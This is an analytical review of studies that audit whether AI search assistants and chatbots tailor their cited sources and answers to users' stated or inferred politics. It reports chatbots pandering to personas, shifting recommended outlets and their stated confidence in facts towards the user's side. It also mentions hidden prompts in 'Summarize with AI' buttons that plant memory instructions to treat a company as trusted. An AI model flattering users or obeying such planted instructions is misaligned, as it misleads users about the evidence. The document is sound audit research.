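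Liberals and conservatives searched differently, but Google gave both groups largely the same sources. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a "mainstreaming effect". The effect may be more likely in searches about Senate candidates, since searches about one person tend to include that person's name and lead to the same few pages.

For *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), Poudel and Weninger sent 57 debate topics to Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News in the autumn of 2024. They searched for each topic alone, with "Biden" added, and with "Trump" added. Bing and DuckDuckGo were more likely than Google to return right-leaning sources, but adding "Trump" moved the results towards left-leaning sources on all three engines. This is the opposite of what one would expect if "Trump" marked the user as conservative, though Poudel and Weninger caution that these searches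 are about a politician and do not indicate the user's own ideology.

This is probably because search engines favour pages that match the words of the search. Adding "Trump" helps outlets that write a lot about Trump, many of which are critical of him. A phrase used mainly by one side should instead favour that side's outlets, because it matches their articles. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which right-leaning searches about migration returned more anti-migration opinions, and a study in which Bing returned more campaign-related sources for some candidates than for others. Partisan wording can therefore shift the links in either direction, even if the engine treats everyone who types the same words the same way.

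Makhortykh and colleagues compared Democratic, Republican and neutral searches on Google and Bing before the 2024 election. Both engines favoured left-leaning media, though the degree differed between the Democratic and Republican searches. Location and date had little effect on the ordinary results, but boxes such as Google's news block varied more over time and between states. An auditor who mixes the two kinds of result could therefore mistake a change in the news block for an effect of the search's wording.

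Wording can also matter when the links stay the same. Google prints a snippet, a short extract from the page, under each link. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that snippets generally amplify partisanship for both left-leaning and right-leaning searches. A slant score for the website does not measure this effect.

### When a model writes the search

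With a conventional search engine, the user writes the search and decides what to click. An AI search system does much of both. Most of these audits found that the engine ranked results fairly similarly for different personas, but they did not measure how a model makes those choices, so small persona gaps on Google are weak evidence that the gaps in AI search are also small.

A conservative and a liberal might each tell an AI system their politics and then ask, "Does immigration lower wages for American workers?" On a conventional search engine, both would send those exact words, but the AI system could search for "immigration wages Trump policy" for the conservative and "immigration wages research" for the liberal. The engine would then return different pages, though the direction of the difference is hard to predict. Poudel and Weninger's results suggest that adding Trump's name might return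 more left-leaning sources for the conservative, which would make the persona gap negative.

Robertson and colleagues had good reason to adjust for the words in each search, because their participants had chosen those words and the study was measuring what Google added. In AI search, the model writes the searches, so the same adjustment would remove part of the effect under study. Trielli and Diakopoulos' method transfers better. An auditor can collect the searches that the model wrote for each persona and run them all from one browser with no history. If the results differ in slant by more than repeated runs of the same search do, the difference comes from the model's wording.

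A language model chooses which sources to cite, much as a search user chooses which results to click. If the model picked sources as its user would, it could widen a small gap, just as strong partisans did through their clicks on Google.

Carry-over is also harder to avoid in a chat. On Google in 2012, auditors could wait 11 minutes for it to pass, but an opinion in the first message of a chat can influence a search an hour later unless the auditor starts a new session.

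## Tests that tell the system the user's politics

The simplest way to test whether an AI search system tailors its links to the user's politics is to tell it how the user votes. Researchers have done this many times, but they usually scored the answer's text and ignored the links. The fullest test on live web search is the news audit that Minici and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in May 2026. They found no significant effect of the reader's politics. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reader's politics were a side check in a study of something else.

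### Three models against Google News

The main question was how language models compare with Google News as a source of headlines. At 8 p.m. each day from 15 to 21 May 2025, a program prompted GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the latest online news on 24 topics, and looked up the same topics on Google News. The topics ranged from abortion policy and US tariffs to the papal conclave and the M23 rebels' campaign in Congo. About half came from ProCon.org's list of controversial issues. Each topic took its name from a Wikipedia article, to avoid wording that favoured one side.

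Minici and colleagues scored slant from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), using Media Bias/Fact Check's seven categories. They measured reliability with the same organization's factual ratings and, as a second measure, Wikipedia's list of perennial sources. The last two columns below compare each model with Google News on the Media Bias/Fact Check scales.

| System | Links | Different websites | Outlets per topic | Slant | Factual rating |
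|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 | Further right | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 | Further right | Slightly lower |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 | Slightly further left | No significant difference |

"Further right" here means further right than Google News, not necessarily right of centre. Google News gave much more prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than the models did. If those newspapers pulled Google's list to the left, a model could be to the right of Google and still lean left. The study reports differences from Google, so it does not establish which way each model leans.

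The two reliability scales give conflicting results for Claude. The outlets it cited rated slightly below Google's on Media Bias/Fact Check (p = 0.047), but on Wikipedia's list all three models' outlets rated above Google's. The scales covered different sets of links, which may explain the conflict. The published test statistics imply that Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings covered about 86% of the 5,446 links, and Wikipedia's list only about 56%.

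Business deals may also affect the links. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked them higher and gave them more space than the other systems did. If such an influence is the same for every user, it changes the model's baseline slant but not the persona gap.

### What the 16 simulated readers can establish

For the persona check, Minici and colleagues described the reader in the system prompt as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. They reran the whole procedure for all 16 combinations. No combination or pooled group, such as all the right-wing readers, differed significantly from the baseline findings in the variety, concentration, slant or factual reliability of the outlets, or in which outlets the models favoured.

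This is a reasonable answer to their question, which was whether the comparison with Google News depended on one particular prompt, but a poor way to find out whether liberals and conservatives receive different links. Suppose Claude's links were 0.3 points to the right of Google's for left-wing readers and 0.5 points to the right for right-wing readers. Claude would still be to the right of Google News for both groups, despite a persona gap of 0.2.

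Comparing each persona with the baseline can also miss a gap that comparing the personas with each other would find. Suppose the right-wing readers' links average 0.04 to the right of the baseline and the left-wing readers' links 0.04 to the left, and the difference between any two conditions has a standard error of 0.025. Neither shift is significant on its own (p = 0.11), but the 0.08 gap between the two groups is (p = 0.001).

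The design would allow this direct comparison. Every left-wing reader has a right-wing twin with the same wealth, sex and age, so there are eight matched pairs for each topic:

gap(q) = average over the eight pairs of (slant for the right-wing reader − slant for the left-wing reader)

Even a single list per reader and topic would give 192 matched pairs for each model, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports this comparison. They also omit the number of lists collected for the 16 readers, the size of any differences and the intervals around them, so nobody can tell whether the gap was near zero or was modest and the test missed it. The paper lists political orientation as future work, although left or right ideology was one of the four traits.

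A separate check suggests that comparing the links directly could be quite sensitive. When Minici and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o-Mini about ten topics, the median overlap between two sets of links was 0.8. Overlap is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.8 share about nine links. If the lists for left-wing and right-wing twins had an overlap of only 0.5, or fewer than seven shared links out of ten, that would be good evidence that the label changed the links, even if the average slant stayed the same.

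The task probably limited the effect of the user's politics. The prompt asked for the ten latest articles, so a model that followed it closely would choose by date. Some topics, such as the conclave and the M23 campaign, also give a model little reason to treat American liberals and conservatives differently, and including them in the average would dilute any gap on abortion or gun control. Most importantly, the models were only listing headlines. A model might choose a source the user trusts when it has to support a contested claim.

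The null result is more informative because the prompt's wording meant the label could be read as a request for partisan news. The label still had little effect, so these models were probably not very sensitive to it.

The same may not be true of newer models, since Hagar found a persona gap of about 0.16 in six models from October 2026. The two studies also differ in the task, where the label was placed and how pages were supplied, and any of these could explain the different results. But Hagar's finding is a good reason not to assume that current models ignore a user's stated politics when they choose sources.

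### Tests from 2026

No 2026 study appears to have told a system with live web search the user's politics and then compared the slant of its citations. Hagar scored citations but held the search results constant. Törnberg and Schimmel scored multiple-choice answers rather than citations in an April 2026 experiment that included 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) reports a preregistered experiment of 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. He randomly assigned the user's political identity and scored the systems' answers and refusals. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. All six systems accommodated the user on pizza, but five did not change their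 position for any user on settled topics such as climate change and Nazism.

The pizza question is worth copying in a citation audit. If a system changes its links for a vegetarian who asks about protein but not for a conservative who asks about wages, the auditor knows that the system can tailor links but did not do so for politics. Timoneda's results also suggest that a model might cite the same sources to all users on some of Minici and colleagues' topics, such as climate change and sea-level rise, but change them on others, such as abortion and gun control.

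MIT's LLM Election Observatory audited chatbot answers about the 2026 midterms. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, describe it as one of several audits that cover what models say, how accurate they are and how answers shift with a voter's preferences. They give no figures for those shifts and do not mention any scoring of links. They distinguish these audits from their own study, which recorded the sources that five models searched for and cited. In that study, they asked the same question about every Senate race and did not vary the voter's politics.

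### Why text and links can move separately

An earlier MIT study is good evidence that a stated identity can change the text of an answer. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 election questions, each in 22 forms, including some that began "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". They asked 12 models these questions almost daily from July to November 2024 and, according to Fortune (2025), collected more than 16 million responses.

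Cen and colleagues compared answers by converting each into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then calculating the cosine distance between each pair. This distance is 0 if the two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Answers to users with different stated identities were about 0.08 apart on average. That figure covers traits such as ethnicity and gender as well as party, and part of it is noise, since answers also varied from day to day when the prompt stayed the same. Cosine distance also doesn't show whether an answer moved towards the user's side.

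GPT-4o showed the clearest sign of a party effect. Its answers to Democrats and Republicans differed from each other and from its answers to every other group. In a more concrete example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked about the healthcare debate before 2024. Its answer to a self-described Republican began with Republican priorities and went on to health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Its answer to a Democrat began with the Democratic case for wider access and included Medicare for All. The two answers shared much of their content but differed in order, emphasis and wording.

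This analysis used models without web access, so there were no links to score. If Claude had searched the web, it could have run the same search for both users and cited the same overview of the Affordable Care Act, but still opened one answer with costs and the other with access. The persona gap in citations would then be zero even though the text differed.

Something similar may have happened with real ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterms. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares answers that 160 people received in their own accounts with memory on and off. Memory moved the text towards the user's side by 0.10 standard deviations, but the researchers found no substantial difference in sources. They did not tell ChatGPT anyone's politics, so the study does not test stated identity, but it suggests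 that an answer can become more partisan without a noticeable change in its sources.

The reverse can happen when a label changes the model's search terms but hardly affects the writing. One user's search could return the New York Post and the other's NPR, both reporting the same government study. The two answers would then give the same estimate but link to outlets with different slants. Training could encourage this if developers reward balanced wording without checking the sources.

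Links can also change for reasons unrelated to the user. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information. When the Princeton researchers repeated their experiment about a week after the election, ChatGPT had stopped citing it. The questions were now in the past tense, as in "Who should I have voted for?", and a voting guide is of little use after an election. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the personalization of the text remained largely unchanged.

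### Users who never state their politics

A test with a stated identity can show whether a system reacts to a label, and it is the easiest kind of persona test to control. But Cen and colleagues do not expect users to share demographic information in lines such as "I am a Republican".

A label gives the system the user's politics, which it would otherwise have to infer before it could tailor its answers to them. A system might react strongly to "I am a Republican" but fail to infer that a user who complains about gun laws is one. It might also respond directly to the user's opinions without inferring her party. Fu and colleagues found that models that shift most in response to a label tend to shift least in response to an opinion, so an auditor cannot estimate the effect on unlabelled users by scaling down the effect of a label.

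Memory makes the boundary less clear. If a system turns a year of chats into a note that the user is a Republican, it receives her next question along with a label she never typed. A stated-identity test can measure how such a note affects the links, but not how often the system writes one or how often the note is wrong.

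## Tests where the system must infer the user's politics

Few people tell a chatbot their politics. When Bisbee and colleagues searched several hundred thousand real conversations with ChatGPT, they found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative. For almost everyone else, a system could tailor its links only by inferring the user's politics from opinions, choice of words or memories of earlier chats.

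The most detailed test of this is an experiment by Bisbee and colleagues, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It found that chatbots strongly tailored the news outlets they recommended, but it did not measure citations. The closest evidence on citations comes from tests of memory in real ChatGPT accounts.

### Five characters who never name their side

In January and February 2026, Bisbee and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 play the user in conversations with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok. They wrote five characters: a progressive activist, a mainstream liberal, a centrist, a mainstream conservative and a populist right-wing activist. They call the two activists "extreme". They wrote confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions of each character, and ran each of the 15 versions 100 times.

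In every session, the character discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in random order. DeepSeek wrote a paragraph or two at a time, in the style of a social media post, and tried to persuade the chatbot. It ended a discussion with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. The characters argued positions without naming their ideology. For example, the mainstream conservative argued that voter ID laws are a reasonable safeguard, and the populist argued that drug companies and their regulators are financially compromised.

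The chatbots also recommended news outlets, which Bisbee and colleagues sorted by AllSides rating. For each rating category, the table shows the share of Grok's suggestions that went to each persona.

| Persona | Left | Lean left | Centre | Lean right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Mainstream liberal | 21% | 43% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Centrist | 12% | 24% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
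| Mainstream conservative | 4% | 8% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Extreme conservative | 3% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 52% |

The lists overlapped mainly on centrist outlets. The two liberals received 36% of the suggestions of those outlets, and the two conservatives received 38%. For left-wing outlets, the shares were 81% and 7%.

Each column adds up to about 100%, so a row does not show the mix of outlets that one persona received. Calculating a persona gap also requires the number of outlets of each kind that Grok suggested. Suppose it made 100 suggestions in every category, scored in equal steps from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The mainstream conservative's suggestions would average +0.48 and the mainstream liberal's −0.39, a gap of 0.87. With 100 left, 400 lean-left, 400 centre, 50 lean-right and 50 right suggestions instead, the same percentages would give +0.07 and −0.35, a gap of 0.42. Either gap would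 be much larger than the 0.16 that Hagar found in citations with a one-line label, but a request for outlets invites tailoring, unlike a factual question.

ChatGPT also tailored its outlets, but it spread liberal and centrist ones more widely across the personas. To compare the two chatbots' book recommendations numerically, Bisbee and colleagues classified 61 prominent authors as left, centre or right. Books by these authors made up about half of all those recommended. If the persona had made no difference, the liberal pair of personas and the conservative pair would each have received about 40% of the recommendations in every category.

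| Personas | ChatGPT, left-wing authors | ChatGPT, right-wing authors | Grok, left-wing authors | Grok, right-wing authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two liberals | 51% | 14% | 84% | 6% |
| Centrist | 20% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Two conservatives | 29% | 76% | 2% | 85% |

ChatGPT recommended left-wing authors to everyone. It seldom recommended right-wing authors, and mostly to conservatives. Grok recommended each side's authors almost only to users on that side. Both systems also tailored some of their recommendations of authors whom the researchers had classified as centrist. The extreme conservative received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell and 62% of Grok's. A slant score would miss this because Orwell scores zero no matter who receives the recommendation. A citation audit could likewise miss a system that gives each side different centrist websites, so it should compare the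 lists of cited websites as well as their average slant.

The chatbots also moved towards the persona's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. The confidence they expressed in the same facts, such as the security of the 2020 election, varied with the persona.

### Could the chatbots tell who was who?

Bisbee and colleagues tested whether the characters were recognizable by showing GPT-4o the characters' opening messages and asking it to choose among the five identities.

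| True persona | Exact persona named | Correct side named | Opposite side named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| Mainstream liberal | 36% | 58% | 0% |
| Centrist | 100% | – | – |
| Mainstream conservative | 48% | 80% | 1% |
| Extreme conservative | 59% | 61% | 36% |

The most surprising error is in the last row, where GPT-4o misclassified more than a third of the extreme conservative's openings as an extreme liberal's. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the far left and the far right can sound alike because both distrust institutions. GPT-4o also misclassified 42% of the mainstream liberal's openings as the centrist's.

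Errors like these can hide tailoring. Suppose a system guesses the user's side from the opening message, then moves its links 0.10 towards that side. The mainstream conservative's links would move to the right by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.01), or 0.079 on average. The extreme conservative's would move by only 0.10 × (0.61 − 0.36), or 0.025, because the wrong guesses cancel out more than half of the right ones. An auditor might conclude that the system hardly tailors its links to the far right, when it often took the user for a left-winger. Real systems may never make an explicit guess, but auditors who find a small gap with inferred identity should still report a recognition rate with it.

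ChatGPT expressed different levels of confidence in the 2020 election to the two conservative personas, even though GPT-4o, used as a classifier, had trouble telling them apart. Bisbee and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT responds to cues too subtle for a classifier. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was given only one message, while ChatGPT had the whole conversation. The personas also made different claims about elections, and ChatGPT could have responded to those without inferring anything about the speaker.

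A second check tested whether the personas kept their positions. If DeepSeek had drifted towards the chatbot's view while playing a persona, the signal of the user's politics would have weakened, and some of the apparent agreement would have come from the persona giving way. GPT-4o read the full transcripts and judged that the persona held its position in over 85% of conversations for the great majority of combinations of persona, tone and topic. Confrontational personas almost never wavered. The curious centrist was the least steady, abandoning its position on elections in 11% of conversations. These results are reassuring, but GPT-4o was grading conversations with ChatGPT, which ran the same model, so people should also read a sample of the transcripts.

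### Separating the user from the argument

The main weakness of the design is that the personas differ in what they say as well as in who they seem to be. By the end of a session, the populist has said a lot about captured regulators and censorship, and the mainstream liberal about disinformation and medical expertise. A chatbot could recommend different outlets simply because those outlets cover the subjects each persona raised. In an AI search system, the personas' words could end up in the search queries and bring back different pages, even if the system ignored the user's identity.

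The restaurant recommendations are the best evidence against a purely topical explanation. The extreme liberal persona received 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions of health-food restaurants, and the other four personas received between 13% and 20% each. Choosing a restaurant has little to do with immigration, elections or vaccines, so if the personas all asked for restaurants in the same terms, the chatbot must have responded to something broader than the subject under discussion. But the effect was concentrated in one persona and one type of food. Suggestions of American restaurants, bars and pizzerias were spread almost evenly across the personas.

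A cleaner test reveals the user's politics on one subject and asks about another. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Democratic or Republican voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on unrelated subjects. The answers still followed the user's apparent politics. Without any statements, they most resembled the answers to left-leaning personas. The study compared the text of the answers, not their links, but its design would suit a citation audit. The user could give an opinion about gun laws and then ask whether immigration lowers wages, so that no argument about immigration could influence the search.

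A user's opinions on the subject itself can have a very large effect on a model's answers. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* tested models including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast by asking which party each of 36,300 fictional Japanese voters should support. Changing a voter's position on a single policy moved the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than changing any demographic trait did. Voting advice should depend on policy positions, so this isn't pandering. But it is a warning to auditors, because a persona that argues about policy gives models the kind of information that affects their answers most.

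Another control would keep the argument but remove the user's identity. One user could write, "I think large-scale illegal immigration pushes down wages," and another, "For a class, I have to summarize a column arguing that large-scale illegal immigration pushes down wages." Both would then ask the same question. If the slant of the cited links shifted equally for both, the argument would be enough to explain it. If it shifted only for the first user, the system would be responding to her holding that opinion.

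Another limit is that the test has only five characters, two of them conservative. Repeating each version 100 times measures precisely how the chatbots treat those five, but an evangelical pensioner and a libertarian programmer might both vote Republican and sound nothing like either conservative character. Characters are clusters, as questions are, so an audit meant to describe conservatives in general needs dozens of different conservative characters, with fewer repeats of each.

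### Is a model playing a person too easy to read?

A conversation between two models may not resemble one between a person and a model. DeepSeek's messages are more coherent and better argued than most people's, and it was instructed to persuade, whereas many users only want an answer. Bisbee and colleagues accept this limitation and regard their estimates as an upper bound on what would happen in practice, because real users signal their politics less clearly.

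For a single short chat, that is probably right. It is less certain for someone who has used the same account for two years, since a long history can reveal more than any of these debates did. In the study's data, the chatbot's replies became slightly closer in meaning to the persona's messages with each turn, by about 0.0016 in cosine similarity, and were also closer on topics that came later in the session. Some of this may be the ordinary convergence of any long conversation, but the effect showed no sign of levelling off.

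Bisbee and colleagues looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations that people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. The researchers compiled 60 pairs of terms that liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". They scored each user's wording and ChatGPT's replies from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They left out users who had asked for a particular point of view, for example by requesting an essay in favour of stricter border control.

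Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. Adjusting for topic, country and model did not change the figure, but it rose to 0.42 when comparing conversations by the same user.

Bisbee and colleagues read this as evidence that pandering does not depend on an artificially detailed persona. But the comparison within users suggests that political identity is not the cause. A person's politics seldom change from one chat to the next, so the chatbot was probably responding to the user's wording. Repeating the user's term is also normal in conversation, and someone who asks about the "death tax" may be confused by an answer that seems to be about something else. Whatever its cause, the habit could affect citations, because a model that adopts the user's vocabulary may use it in web searches.

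Answering the question about sources directly would have required conversations in which the user revealed an ideology, asked for a recommendation and received the name of an outlet. WildChat contained too few of them.

### What assistants remember about their users

Memory makes inference easier because the system can draw on more than the current conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Personal data appeared in 28% of the entries and psychological insights in 52%. According to Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise*, the personal data included health, relationships and location, and the insights covered personality traits, motivations, goals and states of mind. Political views would be only a part of either category.

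Most of the entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said, but the rest could be mistaken. Dir.bg's *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си*, a Bulgarian news report on the study, describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT recorded that he liked Nirvana, though he had never said so. Similarly, if a student asked for the best arguments against gun control, ChatGPT might record that she opposes it and later give her links to more right-leaning sources, even though her politics hadn't changed.

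These figures come from only 80 volunteers, who used European data-protection law to obtain their records from OpenAI. Of these, 65 had memory entries, with an average of about 32 each. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, which now also summarizes past conversations. An audit that copies the old entry format may therefore test a signal that current users no longer send.

More recently, Princeton CITP asked participants in its two midterm audits to have ChatGPT describe the information it had about them from past conversations. The descriptions mentioned conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the election and 50% about a week after it. These descriptions may be incomplete or wrong, and the audit had just sent a series of election questions through the same accounts, which could have inflated the numbers. A conversation about elections also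 doesn't necessarily reveal which side a user is on, since she may only have asked when the polls close.

### Does memory change the links?

In April 2026, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news sources that chatbots present. It described research at MIT and Penn State that compared 38 people's interactions with several models, with and without memory. Memory made the models more likely to reflect users' values and political beliefs back at them, but this finding concerns the text the models wrote, not the news sources they presented.

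Princeton CITP's midterm audits come closest to filling the gap. Participants in five states with competitive Senate races completed a survey about their politics. A browser extension then submitted each audit question to ChatGPT four times from the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of the text without being told which answers were personalized.

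The repeated answers without memory measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary on their own, as in the sandwich test for housing audits. Before the election, answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. Princeton CITP ran a second round with 167 people from 11 to 14 November and found that this difference was 0.16. The shift towards the participant's own side was 0.10 in the first round and 0.08 in the second, when it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Memory clearly changed the answers, but there is weaker evidence that it moved them towards the user's politics.

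Memory had an even smaller effect on sources. In the first version of its report, which Nieman Lab quoted on 10 November, Princeton CITP found that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. In the 18 November version, it reported no substantial difference in sources. The earlier finding would be easy to miss in a slant score, since most editorial scales don't rate government websites.

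Even a firm null result on sources would leave the persona gap open, because comparing memory on with memory off averages over both parties. If memory moved Republicans' links 0.10 to the right and Democrats' links 0.10 to the left, the average change would be zero in a balanced sample. The useful quantity is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect of memory on the gap = (slant with memory on − slant with memory off, for Republicans) − (slant with memory on − slant with memory off, for Democrats)

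This formula removes anything about a participant that stays the same in both settings, such as where she lives. That is an advantage over comparing Republicans' links with Democrats' directly. But it also leaves out any tailoring that remains when memory is off. Princeton CITP notes that models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data, all of which may indicate her politics.

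Using real people makes the estimates less precise. If the change in slant varies between participants with a standard deviation of 0.20, a study of 80 Republicans and 80 Democrats has a standard error of 0.20 × √(2/80), or 0.032, and a minimum detectable effect of 0.089. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 250 people from each party. Five competitive states could supply that many, but the study would cost much more than an audit through the API.

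A chatbot's memory can also change which links it cites for reasons unrelated to politics. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons, some of which told chatbots to remember the company as a trusted source. If an account's memory contains such an instruction, the chatbot may cite that company whether the user is liberal or conservative. CJR also describes tests from July 2025 in which deleted memories sometimes resurfaced, so auditors who build their own accounts should create a new one for each persona rather than wipe and reuse an old one.

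### Replaying real histories before a fixed question

A researcher can study real signals under controlled conditions by replaying people's past conversations, with their consent, before asking the model a question. Volunteers can export their chats or request them under data-protection law, as the users in Zannettou's study did. They also complete a survey about their politics, which the researcher does not show to the model. She removes names and other identifying details, places each history in a new session through the API and asks, "Does immigration lower wages for American workers?"

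Comparing the links a model gives after Republicans' and Democrats' histories measures a realistic persona gap but doesn't show its cause. Real Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, region, occupation and much else, and these differences affect their histories. A researcher can learn more by running each history in three versions: in full, with every political message removed, and with the same number of randomly chosen non-political messages removed. The third version serves as a control because it shortens the history without changing its political content.

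Suppose the gap is 0.12 with full histories, 0.12 with messages cut at random, and 0.08 with the political messages removed. A third of the gap would then depend on what users had said about politics, and the rest would come from everything else, such as questions about deer hunting or city cycling. Asking an assistant to ignore political opinions would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

Replaying has two drawbacks. The old replies in the transcript may come from a model that the company has since withdrawn, so the model being tested would be responding partly to the older model's style. Consumer apps also usually select from the history or summarize it rather than giving the model all of it, which may remove or exaggerate signs of the user's politics. Auditors can address both problems by asking some of the same volunteers to enter the question in their own accounts, as the Princeton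 participants did, and checking whether the replayed histories predict the links they receive.

Donated conversations can also be studied as they are, with the questions people asked and the links they received. They show which signals users send and how often. They cannot isolate how the system responds to the user, because liberals and conservatives ask different questions. The sample will also lean towards people who are comfortable sharing their chats, who may be unusually guarded about politics.

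### A scale from faint to explicit cues

A dose-response series asks the same question after cues of increasing strength, covering the range from inferred to stated identity. Each cue appears in an earlier message, followed by the same scripted reply, such as "Thanks, I'll keep that in mind", so the model's earlier words do not differ between personas.

| Strength of cue | Left version | Right version |
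|---|---|---|
| 1. Taste | I listen to a lot of indie folk. | I listen to a lot of country music. |
| 2. Opinion on another subject | I think gun laws should be stricter. | I think gun laws are strict enough. |
| 3. Opinion on the same subject | I think the country should admit more immigrants. | I think the country should admit fewer immigrants. |
| 4. Stated vote | I usually vote Democratic. | I usually vote Republican. |

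At each step, the researcher has the model answer the question about wages and scores the links. In a separate session, she asks it to guess how the user votes. These guesses measure how strongly the cue actually signals the user's politics. The results may not match the order of the table, since an opinion about guns could reveal more than an opinion about immigration.

Suppose the model guesses the user's politics correctly 55%, 80%, 85% and 99% of the time from four cues, the third being an opinion about immigration and the fourth a stated vote. Persona gaps of 0.01, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.10 would rise with the model's accuracy, as expected if the system tailors its links to the user's political identity. Gaps of 0, 0, 0.10 and 0 would suggest that the system responds to the content of the immigration opinion. If a gap appeared only with the stated vote, the system might be treating that statement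 as a request for partisan sources, and most users, who never make such a statement, would be unaffected.

Researchers can also weight the gaps in the series by how openly users reveal their politics. If donated histories showed that 70% of users give no cue stronger than taste, 25% reveal an opinion and 5% state their vote, then gaps of 0.01, 0.065 and 0.10 respectively would average 0.028. A study that tested only the stated vote would report 0.10, more than three times as much.

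## What deployed systems cite when the user's politics are unknown

Most studies of AI citations use no persona. Researchers collect the links that AI search systems give, either to real users whose politics nobody recorded or to automated browsers with personalization turned off. They can use these links to measure overall slant but not a persona gap.

### Real users' questions

AI Search Arena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two AI search models and pick the better one. Yang analysed 24,069 of these conversations from seven weeks in the spring of 2025. They contained more than 366,000 citations, 9% of which led to news outlets. He sorted the outlets into left, centre and right using DomainDemo, and into high and low reliability using pooled ratings.

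| Provider | Left | Centre | Right | High reliability | Low reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 10.3% |

The reliability figures cover only citations of rated outlets. Yang's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, probably by mistake, since Google's three shares would then add up to 102.3%.

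Links to left-leaning outlets outnumbered links to right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and almost 50 to 1 for OpenAI. Most links went to centrist outlets, but that broad category includes the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian. Some of the left-leaning share also comes from foreign outlets, with El País, Le Monde and the Russian site RBC supplying 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points. DomainDemo scores these outlets by the Americans who share them, who may be mostly Democrats.

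OpenAI's models look more centrist than the others mainly because 35% of their news citations go to two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press. Without these agencies, the left-leaning share would be about 22% for OpenAI, 24% for Perplexity and 27% for Google.

The questions could also have affected the results, so Yang ran a regression on 9,098 English-language answers that adjusted for topic, question purpose, the user's country and answer length. Providers still differed in slant after the adjustment, but their reliability ranking changed. Google's models cited a higher share of reliable sources than Perplexity's in the raw figures, but a lower share after the adjustment.

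Most of the questions were about subjects like technology, sport and entertainment, so the figures are weak evidence of what the same models would cite on immigration or abortion. They are also not strictly a baseline, because real users' wording can reveal their politics, and the system may have responded to that.

### Which answers users preferred

If users preferred answers that cite their own side, developers would have a commercial reason to tailor links. Yang's finding that the slant of cited news did not significantly affect users' choices comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that

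probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, including its length, its number of citations and the shares of its news links that go to left-leaning, right-leaning and low-reliability outlets. The weights are the ones that best fit the users' choices. Longer answers won more often, but neither the slant nor the reliability of the cited news had a significant effect.

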